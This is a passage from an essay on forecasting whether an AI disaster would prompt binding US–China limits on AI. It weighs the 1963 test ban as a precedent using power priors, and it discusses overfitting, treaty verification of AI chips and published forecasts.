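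For yes-or-no outcomes the calculation is easy. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, give the rule, which multiplies each past success and failure by the weight before adding it to the count. A forecaster who starts at Beta(1, 9) and adds one success therefore reaches

(1 + w) ÷ (10 + w)

| Weight given to 1963 | Starting from Beta(1, 9) | Starting from Beta(1, 1) |
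|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.524 |
| 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.545 |
| 0.4 | 0.135 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.667 |

In medicine, the weight given to an earlier trial can decide whether a drug seems to work. One of Ibrahim and Chen's examples uses a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 823 patients to help analyse a later trial with 183. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, reanalysed the same data on a scale where a negative number means that the drug helped. With no weight on the earlier trial, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.80 to 0.70, so AZT might have helped or harmed. With full weight, it ran from −0.65 to −0.11, which suggests that AZT helped. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying both small and large weights rather than relying on a single choice.

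Doctors are also selective about which earlier trials they use. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six tests for an earlier trial, including whether it used the same treatment, the same rules for admitting patients and the same way of judging results. The missile crisis would fail most of these tests, but forecasters use it because they have nothing better.

Giving the 1963 case a low weight moves the estimate back toward its starting point, which isn't necessarily pessimistic. Failures should face the same test as successes, so if Cuba counts at 0.2 because missiles are not software, Bhopal's weight should also depend on how much it has to do with software. If all fourteen scares in the earlier table count at 0.2, Laplace's method under the strict rule gives 29% instead of 19%, because there is less evidence to pull the estimate down from 50%.

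### Why one case cannot reveal its own weight

It would be better to get the weight from data than from judgement. A hierarchical model tries to do this. It gives each setting, such as nuclear crises or AI incidents, its own rate, and assumes that these rates scatter around a common average. If they scatter very little, one setting is a good guide to another. Chen and Ibrahim worked out the weight that makes the power prior agree with such a model:

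w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2nτ² ÷ σ²)

Here n is the number of past observations, σ² is the variance of a single observation and τ² is the variance of the true rates between settings. If every setting has the same rate, τ² is 0 and the weight is 1. The formula is for measurements that follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for one treaty. With a rate near 10%, σ² is 0.09. The weight is then 0.82 if rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and 0.33 if they differ by 30.

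Nobody knows how much these rates differ, and, as Chen and Ibrahim acknowledge, the old data usually provide little information about the difference. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes how much to borrow from old data as a question that had stayed open since the power prior was introduced. The paper's answer depends on how well the old data fit the new, and there are no AI treaties to compare with the test ban.

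Even a second dataset reveals surprisingly little about how much weight to give the first. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) examines two trials of the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection, which had almost identical risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17. A statistician who began by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally probable would still have learned hardly anything about the right weight. Even if the trials had matched perfectly and included unlimited patients, the average weight would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.6. Pawel and colleagues write that estimating the variation between settings from two datasets "seems like an impossible task", because the estimate depends on the number of datasets rather than the number of patients in each.

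In a simple model, the 1963 test ban alone gives no evidence about whether nuclear scares and AI incidents lead to treaties at the same rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they share one rate and an 80% chance that their rates are unrelated, with a Beta(1, 9) prior on each rate. The test ban had a 10% chance of happening in either case, so it leaves the 20% unchanged. A treaty after the next AI incident would be more informative. Given the test ban, such a treaty has an 18% chance if the rate is shared and a 10% chance if it isn't, so it would raise the 20% to 31%. An incident with no treaty would lower it only to about 19%.

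The forecast for AI in this example is 11.6%, almost the same as the 11.8% from a weight of 0.2. So a forecaster can treat the weight as roughly the probability that AI incidents follow the same pattern as nuclear crises.

Data from more settings would help us estimate how much carries over from a nuclear crisis to an AI incident. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes models that give each past source its own weight while pooling information across all of them. The fourteen scares cover only three settings. If the true rate were 14% in every setting, four accidents in a row without a limit, as in the earlier table, would still happen 54% of the time. The table is therefore compatible with anything from no variation between settings to a great deal, so the estimate has to rest on a judgement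 about how alike the two situations are.

### The two situations side by side

| Feature | Missile crisis and test ban | AI incident and possible limit | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding states | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China | Raises it |
| Danger to leaders | Immediate | Depends on what they infer from the incident | Raises it somewhat |
| Who has the technology | A few governments | Many companies in several states | Lowers it |
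| Kind of event | Confrontation between the future parties | Probably an accident or misuse | Lowers it |
| Responsibility | Clear within days | Open to dispute | Lowers it |
| Checking compliance | Explosions detectable from afar | Large sites visible, their work hidden | Lowers it |
| Draft treaty | Tabled by two governments | Written by researchers and campaigners | Lowers it for now |
| Main military programme | Continued underground | Depends on the limit | Raises it for narrow limits only |
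| Commercial value at stake | Almost none | Very large | Lowers it |

Most of the rows lower the weight, but they are not votes of equal size, and the first two deserve a proper hearing.

### Great powers and frightened leaders

The Moscow talks succeeded because two rival great powers wanted a treaty, and a serious limit on AI would also depend mainly on two, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Those two countries would at first be the only members of its governing council, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow them. Few of the responses to the other scares in the table depended so much on two governments.

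In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite the missile crisis as a sign that threats of such size can produce "deep and relatively quick international cooperation", even between rivals. They add that states might still insist on being able to check each other.

Leaders' own safety is another reason to compare an AI incident to the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev could have died in the war they were trying to avoid. Most disasters, like the gas leak at Bhopal, don't endanger heads of government, so they can wait and see whether the public demands action. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone point out that this would include presidents and their families. Leaders who believed this would presumably treat AI as they treat the threat of war, and on this point a nuclear crisis is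 a much better comparison than a factory accident.

Leaders who understand that they are in danger have a reason to act before an incident. That understanding raises the chance of limits whether or not an incident happens, so it may do little to increase the difference an incident makes. Fear also isn't enough by itself. In 1946 both the American and the Soviet governments told the United Nations that they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on inspections or on who should give up what first. The test ban came 17 years later.

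### A disaster from a weaker system

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether an incident would frighten leaders about the right thing. It argues that any disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a "much dumber AI", because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to switch it off. Governments might then respond only to what the weaker system had done. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

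Yudkowsky and Soares offer COVID-19 as a comparison. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadlier in the laboratory. A laboratory leak might then have caused the pandemic, but in August 2025 the research was still continuing worldwide with few restrictions.

In October 1962 leaders narrowly avoided the war they feared, which would have been fought with weapons both sides already had, so they did not need to infer the danger from a smaller event. An AI failure that kills forty hospital patients puts no president at risk, and it frightens a president only if someone convincingly explains what a stronger system could do. This considerably weakens the argument from leaders' own safety.

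The objection is weaker against binding limits in general. A treaty that restricted the use of AI in biology would be a binding limit even if it did nothing about superintelligence. The remedy did not match the scare in 1963 either, when a confrontation over missiles led to a ban on tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something similar could happen with AI. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before 11 September 2001, and they used the attacks as an opportunity even though Iraq had little to do with them. Officials who had prepared a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

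### Companies, blame and money

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison saw between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large factories. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish.

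Holdouts also matter more when there are more developers. The test ban could hold without France and China, but a halt to advanced AI would be less robust to holdouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

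The missile crisis was a quarrel between the same governments that later signed the treaty. After an accident in one company's data centre, or a crime by one of its customers, that company's own government can regulate it, while foreign governments can criticise. An accident has the advantage that neither government has threatened the other, so neither has to back down in public. However, none of the four accidents in the earlier table led to a limit.

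Clear evidence of the cause was one of the five conditions for agreement, and an AI incident may not provide it. Aerial photographs showed whose missiles were in Cuba. After an AI incident, the user, the developer and the business that deployed the system could each blame the others, and engineers may be unable to settle the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a cabin fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. An AI company typically retrains a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering what went wrong.

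Commercial interests hardly mattered in 1963. The closest to one in the banned tests was Project Plowshare, an American programme intended to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. Limits on AI would affect a huge industry, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on companies and financial markets. The treaty would still let people use existing models. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 report that lobbyists appeared to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would make America lose its lead to China.

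The 1963 treaty also let weapons laboratories keep testing underground. A limit on training the most capable AI models would stop AI developers' main activity, so the test ban is poor evidence that governments would accept such a limit. It is better evidence about a narrow ban that leaves the main programmes alone, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

### What a foreign government could check

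An explosion in the atmosphere was itself evidence that a country had broken the test ban. A satellite may find a data centre, but a photograph can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is and make sure that nobody is hiding any.

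*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well AI chips can be located and traced to their owners. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but the ownership of the other 4.5 million is less certain. A more thorough search would find more, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

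The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Satellites can reliably find only collections about 600 times larger than the smallest one it forbids. Finding the rest would depend on intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers.

Delay makes AI training harder to detect, whereas an atmospheric nuclear explosion was as easy to detect in 1973 as in 1963. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, well below what satellites can reliably spot. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as chips.

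New chips are easier to control than existing ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track chips from these factories and keep them in monitored buildings, where inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. They expect efforts to find existing chips to fail first as the limit gets lower.

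Checking what known chips are doing is partly a matter of unfinished engineering. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do it:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

States could start on the last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Cheats could probably evade the first three until research is much further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, including meters on chips and remote off-switches, are still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic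 design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but does not address hidden chips.

Inspectors have firmer measurements for nuclear weapons than for AI models. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI model is dangerous.

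AI training resembles the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out, so in this respect the precedent is more discouraging than encouraging. Training takes place out of sight, and checking it probably requires inspectors, who might also learn secrets worth stealing.

### Draft agreements in 2026

Anyone negotiating a limit on AI today could draw on existing work. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing an agreement and find that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on new or hidden ones. Scher and colleagues provide a full treaty text that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum in 2025. The treaty would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add limits in stages.

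Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology executives make legal work between states urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. The engineering studies suggest that hoping for such verification is reasonable for large, declared sites but optimistic for everything else.

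These drafts come from researchers and campaigners, whereas two governments had proposed a test ban by August 1962, after years of talks. AI seems closer to where the test ban stood in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban. The treaty took another five years. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures. Those would mostly fall on the lower two steps of the scale of outcomes.

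The current state of arms control doesn't help either. The test ban came near the start of a long run of treaties limiting nuclear weapons. An AI limit would have to be agreed after that run ended in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired.

### From features to a number

It is safer to judge the features together and try a few weights for the 1963 precedent than to score each feature and multiply the scores, because the features overlap. Commercial value matters largely because companies own the technology, for example, and the test ban left out underground tests largely because they were hard to check. Multiplying also makes the weight depend on the number of features listed. Someone who thinks 1963 is 70% relevant on each feature would get a weight of 0.08 with seven features and 0.007 with 14, so anyone could dismiss any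 precedent by making a longer list.

The weight given to the 1963 treaty should also depend on the limit being considered. A weight of about 0.4 seems defensible for a narrow ban that governments could check from outside and that left the main AI programmes alone. For a limit on training the most capable models, 0.1 seems generous, and a forecaster could fairly count the treaty as a small failure instead. These figures are judgements, and a reasonable person could halve or double either.

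If company ownership and hidden data centres make AI harder to limit than other technologies, a forecaster should start below 10% as well as discount the test ban, because a low weight on 1963 cannot bring the estimate below its starting point. A forecaster who starts at 5%, with the same strength of prior, and gives the test ban a weight of 0.2 would reach about 7%.

The exact weight given to the test ban makes little difference to a well-read forecaster. Starting from a Beta(1, 9) prior, a weight of 0.1 puts the chance of binding limits at 10.9%, and a weight of 0.4 puts it at 13.5%. If the US and China jointly proposed a draft treaty, AI would look more like the test ban and the higher weight would be easier to defend, but raising the weight would add less than three percentage points. The draft itself would be much stronger evidence about AI than the test ban is.

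## Overfitting, and the cases AI strategists argue from

Giving the 1963 test ban a low weight does not help a forecaster who has already built a theory around it. The forecaster might conclude from that one case that binding limits need a scare as great as a nuclear crisis, a draft treaty and two leaders who write to each other. The theory fits 1963 perfectly because it was drawn from 1963. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means shaping a rule so closely to the known cases that it predicts new ones badly.

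### A sunflower and two curves

Suppose a child measures a sunflower once a week and writes down 12, 18, 33 and 37 centimetres. The plant grows steadily, but the child holds the ruler carelessly and is often a few centimetres out. The best straight line through the measurements rises by 9 centimetres a week and misses all four by up to 3.5 centimetres. A cubic curve, which can rise, fall and rise again, passes exactly through all four. The line predicts 47.5 centimetres for the fifth week, while the curve predicts 10, which is less than the first measurement.

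The curve fits perfectly because it has four adjustable numbers, one for each measurement. It would have passed through any four measurements, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right.

In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a penalty this flexibility deserves:

score = log of the probability the model gives the data − number of adjustable numbers

If the child's errors are typically about 3 centimetres, the line scores −3.2 and the curve scores −4, leaving out a constant they share. The line has the better score even though it fits the measurements worse.

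With only one treaty to fit, even a very simple theory has as much freedom as the cubic curve. "Limits follow a serious scare within a year" fits 1963 exactly, but so do "limits follow when Moscow quarrels with Beijing" and "limits follow when an American president talks about peace at a university". Some of these theories sound less plausible than others, but we judge that from general knowledge about politics, not from the case.

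### Why a successful prediction earns more trust

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober asked in 2004 whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for fitting it afterwards. They imagined two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator waits for all the data, then builds a theory that fits it. Both theories fit all the observations so far.

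Hitchcock and Sober argued that Penny's theory usually deserves more trust. If she had overfitted the early data, her theory would probably have failed on the later data, as the cubic curve would fail in the sunflower's fifth week. Annie's theory has not been tested this way. But prediction has no special value in itself. If we could watch Annie at work and see that she penalised complexity properly, we might trust her theory just as much. Penny's success matters because outsiders usually can't see how a theory was developed, and a correct prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

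People who explain when scares lead to treaties are nearly always in Annie's position, because they knew how Cuba, Chernobyl and COVID-19 had turned out before they proposed their explanations. They may well be right, but the fact that an explanation fits those cases is little evidence for it.

### Famous cases and poor analogies

Overfitting is easy to confuse with availability bias, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because words like "kitchen" come to mind more readily than words like "bake", although K is more often the third letter. Someone who concludes from the memorable case of the Cuban missile crisis that treaties usually follow scares makes the same mistake. A complete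 list of scares would correct that mistake but wouldn't prevent overfitting, because an analyst could still add conditions until a theory matched every entry.

Misusing an analogy is a separate mistake, in which a person applies a conclusion from one case to another that differs in a way that matters. A person can do this without any theory of how often anything happens. Historians and political scientists have studied this mistake closely in American foreign policy.

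Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, examined decisions from the Second World War to Vietnam in his 1973 book *"Lessons" of the Past*. He found that officials are often influenced by what they think history teaches but usually use history badly. They tend to seize on the first parallel they think of, without looking for others or asking how well it fits. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, for example, President Harry Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies had failed to resist aggression in the 1930s.

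Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in 1976 that decision-makers learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their adult lives, and from events with large consequences for their own country. He also argued that they pay more attention to what happened than to why. Nearly everyone in government today lived through COVID-19, but hardly any of them were adults during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. If Jervis is right, the pandemic should influence today's officials more than the missile crisis does.

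Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) looked at the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam. Khong studied both private and public records and concluded that analogies had shaped officials' choice of policy and were not just used to sell it. The most important analogy was the Korean War, which suggested that the United States had to intervene and could succeed, but that too much force might bring in China. This helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson preferred a gradual escalation to the heavier bombing some advisers wanted. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out how Vietnam differed from Korea and argued that the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a better guide, but he persuaded few of his colleagues. Khong thought this was typical, because people choose analogies by surface likeness and then interpret new information to fit them.

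An AI strategist could make any of these mistakes with the 1963 test ban, and each would show up differently. Someone with availability bias would overestimate how many scares led to treaties. Someone misusing the analogy would ignore the differences between missiles and software. Someone who overfitted would expect the next case to repeat the details of the last one, including its speed and the agreement's narrow scope.

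### What forecasters expect after an AI disaster

A few forecasters have estimated the effect of an AI disaster in advance, as Penny would. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about the dangers of AI, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. They were asked whether the United States would restrict the amount of computing allowed for training AI models. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives the median forecast for such restrictions by 2025 as 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't.

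That is an increase of 20 percentage points, but only five or six participants answered each question on average, and Aldred warns against treating the figures as authoritative. The threshold for a "moderate catastrophe" was also very low, since any disaster counted if it led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as a foreign minister, to express concern in public. The participants gave such a disaster an 80% chance of happening by 2030. And American restrictions on American companies would be national rules, which are much easier to adopt than a binding limit between states.

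The United States has adopted no such restriction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) describes American policy as a conscious decision not to regulate AI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

This outcome hardly tests the workshop's forecast. If an event before the deadline counted as a moderate catastrophe, the absence of restrictions was 90% likely under a 10% forecast and 70% likely under a 30% forecast, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If no event counted, the outcome doesn't test the 30% forecast at all. In either case, nobody can check how much an incident raises the chance of restrictions, because we can't observe the same period both with and without one.

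The workshop's participants also gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Joe Biden ordered roughly that in October 2023, about five months after the results came out, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No disaster prompted either decision, so a forecaster who expected rules to change only after a scare would have missed both.

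The participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would agree by 2030 to be open with each other about large training runs. Later forecasts are similar. As of July 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A treaty that only monitors development would count, though it would not set a binding limit.

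The Metaculus question doesn't mention an incident, but the answer still restricts what a consistent forecaster can believe about one:

P(treaty) = P(incident) × P(treaty, if incident) + P(no incident) × P(treaty, if no incident)

If a forecaster accepts both the 19% chance of a treaty by 2030 and the workshop's 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe, the chance of a treaty given such a catastrophe can be at most 19 ÷ 80, or 24%. It reaches that maximum only if a treaty is impossible without a catastrophe. For a deadlier incident with a 20% chance of happening, the maximum is 95%. So these forecasts are compatible with great optimism about the response to a rare, terrible event, but not about the response to the moderate ones that the workshop expected.

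In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which future events would most change people's minds about AI. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, then estimated how each possible answer to these questions would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

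The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% on a scale where 100% is the value of knowing the final answer. The next best scored 3.6%, and a popular question from an existing platform, about computing restrictions, scored 0.13%. These superforecasters expected to learn roughly fifty times as much from the answer to the first question as from the answer to the one about computing restrictions.

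A question can score well only if its answer is uncertain, so the superforecasters evidently did not think history had settled how governments would respond. But the question combines the deaths with the response, and the score can't separate them. Most of the question's value might come from learning that AI can kill on a large scale. The group was also small, with only eight people.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same uncertainty in an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to argue for eight weeks in 2023. Neither group moved far towards the other, and the worried group ended with a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. One of their four main disagreements about the long term was how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics tended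 to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought about what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones. Different readings of one treaty probably don't explain such a deep disagreement.

### Three Mile Island against COVID-19

Among people who write about AI risk, much of the argument over warning shots has been about a nuclear power plant accident and COVID-19. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, responds to a pessimistic argument it attributes to the writer David Chapman and others. The pessimists said that COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost the world more than a year's output, yet governments did little to prevent the next pandemic. They expected governments to do just as little after an AI disaster.

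The post replies with the example of Three Mile Island. The accident is not known to have killed anyone, but the regulations that followed made new American nuclear plants uneconomic. The post argues that the reactions differ because a pandemic seems like a natural event, whereas a meltdown gives the public a company and an industry to blame and punish. A disaster caused by a large technology firm would do the same. The response would be large, though it might be clumsy, and the post compares it to the years after 11 September 2001, which brought new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country".

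Blame does seem important, and the argument explains why the two cases differ instead of just picking one. But as a precedent, Three Mile Island shares a weakness with the test ban. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already stopped most new orders, so it is unclear how much of the industry's decline the accident caused.

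One commenter objected that public pressure had restricted nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons, and that an AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on selling powerful chips to the public while AI laboratories carried on. Another noted that the United States could prevent meltdowns at its own reactors through domestic rules alone, but could not prevent pandemics that way. Domestic rules would probably not be enough for advanced AI either. Three Mile Island is therefore evidence about national regulation, and a poor guide to what rival governments would agree on.

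Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought the post's title was too confident. He considered it entirely plausible that a warning shot would delay advanced AI, or that it would speed it up. He was more confident that a disaster would not make a badly failing civilisation cope reasonably well. If one seemed to, the civilisation would already have been close to coping. The most useful disaster he could imagine, though he didn't expect to see it, was an accident with a narrow AI system 20 to 40 years before machines reached human-level ability, and even that might gain only about five years.

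Bensinger's view resembles the account of 1963 in which the crisis helped because a treaty was already close. However, he doesn't argue from 1963 or any other case. This protects him from overfitting, but it also leaves a forecaster with no cases to count.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, criticised the hope for AI warning shots in her essay *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone*. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The first hospital blames a power cut and the next a bad software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the AI industry may dispute the findings. In her view, an event works as a warning shot only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

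Her best example of success is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had thought for years about whether a machine could master human language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she left her career to campaign. Her reaction fits Jervis's finding that people learn most from what they have experienced themselves, but it is a risky basis for a general rule, because ChatGPT was a product launch and most people who tried it did not become activists.

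Elmore's theory is also hard to test after a disaster, because either a strong or a weak public response can be explained by how well campaigners had prepared people for it. A poll taken before an incident, asking what people would conclude from various kinds of AI failure, would make the theory much easier to test.

Sceptics who argue from COVID-19 can overfit as easily as the optimists. The weak response could have come from the politics of that pandemic, or from the exhaustion of the governments that would have had to prepare for the next one, rather than from a general tendency to ignore disasters. Someone who expects the same apathy after an AI disaster is generalising from one case, as is someone who expects another test ban. Governments also eventually adopted new international health rules, so whether the response failed depends on how failure is defined.

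Mind Matters (2020), an American news site on AI, expected a catastrophe before any serious global regulation of AI and used the ban on chemical weapons as its model. The Geneva Protocol was signed in 1925, ten years after the first large gas attack of the First World War, and it banned using chemical weapons but not making them. This precedent would count as a failure by the three-year standard used for the fourteen scares.

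### Who argues from the missile crisis?

Few AI strategists cite the 1963 test ban, which suggests that they don't base their expectations on it. Many writers mention the Cuban missile crisis and AI together, but mostly to make some other point.

The historian Ferguson comes closest to a full argument from the crisis to AI arms control. He compares the present to the late 1950s and early 1960s, fears a similar confrontation over Taiwan and its chip factories, and wants the United States and China to negotiate a détente that covers AI. Yet he says the superpowers did not reach such agreements until the 1970s, because Moscow would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He mentions the test ban only in passing. He also recommends an agreement rather than predicting one, and he wants governments to reach it without going through a crisis first.

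*Trump and Xi alone may have the chance to stop AI*, a 2026 newspaper column, moves from the missile crisis to an appeal for action on AI, but the treaty it cites is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came nearly six years after the crisis. The remark by Baker and colleagues about quick cooperation between rivals is probably the clearest use of the crisis as grounds for optimism, and it is a brief part of a long paper about verification.

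Several writers use the crisis to argue for better communication. An article on the national security site Lawfare cites the 1963 hotline as a model for an "AI hotline", and Siobhan Kennedy describes talks between American and Chinese officials about a notification system in similar terms. These proposals are on the lowest two steps of the scale of outcomes, and the precedent supports them fairly well.

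Others use the Cuban missile crisis as an example of leaders deciding in a hurry. *The Scramble*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a president who suddenly takes superintelligence seriously. It predicts something like the thirteen days of October 1962, when about fifteen advisers worked with poor information, rather than an orderly treaty negotiation. It recommends preparing a rough interim deal that spies, satellites and existing inspection methods could verify. In *mikko's shortform*, the LessWrong user mikko worries that a sudden AI breakthrough could produce a similar standoff that would be harder to end.

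Some writers on AI also cite the Cuban missile crisis simply as a warning. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* lists it with the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 as times the world came close to nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* concludes that a cautious human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because a machine following the doctrine of 1962 might have attacked.

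Strategists who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have episodes other than the test ban in mind. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the usual comparisons are with the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly on the bomb and the theory of deterrence. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew on the whole nuclear order that has kept the great powers from fighting each other for nearly eight decades. They warned that "history is not a cookbook", and that AI and nuclear weapons differ at least as much as they resemble each other.

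So the charge that strategists have overfitted to 1963 looks mostly wrong. The workshop participants who expected a disaster to help did not cite 1963 either. They repeatedly argued that a shock would make previously unthinkable policies acceptable, which is a general idea about politics. The Cuban missile crisis may still influence people who never mention it. Khong needed private documents to show how much Korea had influenced Johnson's advisers, and nobody has made a comparable study of AI strategists. But the available evidence suggests a different weakness: nearly everyone argues from a handful of famous disasters, of which Cuba is only one.

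### Five conditions and six events

The more careful studies compare several cases to find what the successes had in common. This is better than relying on a single case, but a theory with enough conditions can fit almost any set of cases.

A comparison of about six events produced five conditions for agreement, such as clear evidence of the cause and an institution ready to act. A forecaster could turn these into a score by giving each condition a weight, adding up the weights of the conditions that hold, and predicting an agreement if the total reaches a cut-off. With five weights and one cut-off, the score would have six adjustable numbers for about six events, much as the cubic curve had four for four measurements.

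Suppose that, of six events, one met none of the conditions and the other five met exactly one each, with no two meeting the same one. Each event either led to an agreement or didn't, so there are 64 possible combinations of outcomes. The forecaster can reproduce any of them by adjusting the weights and the cut-off.

The study claims that each condition *helps*, so negative weights are not allowed. An event with no conditions could then succeed only if every other event did too. Even with this restriction, the score can reproduce 33 of the 64 possible records, so the theory deserves only modest credit for fitting the actual one.

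Analysts can also partly choose which conditions an event met. For COVID-19, the comparison of six events treated the World Health Organization as an existing institution and attributed the poor result mainly to politics. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, lists the lack of strong institutions as one of the reasons for the failure, because the organisation was already weak and had no power of enforcement. Both explanations are reasonable, but if analysts can count the same institution as either present or absent, they will rarely find a case that contradicts the condition.

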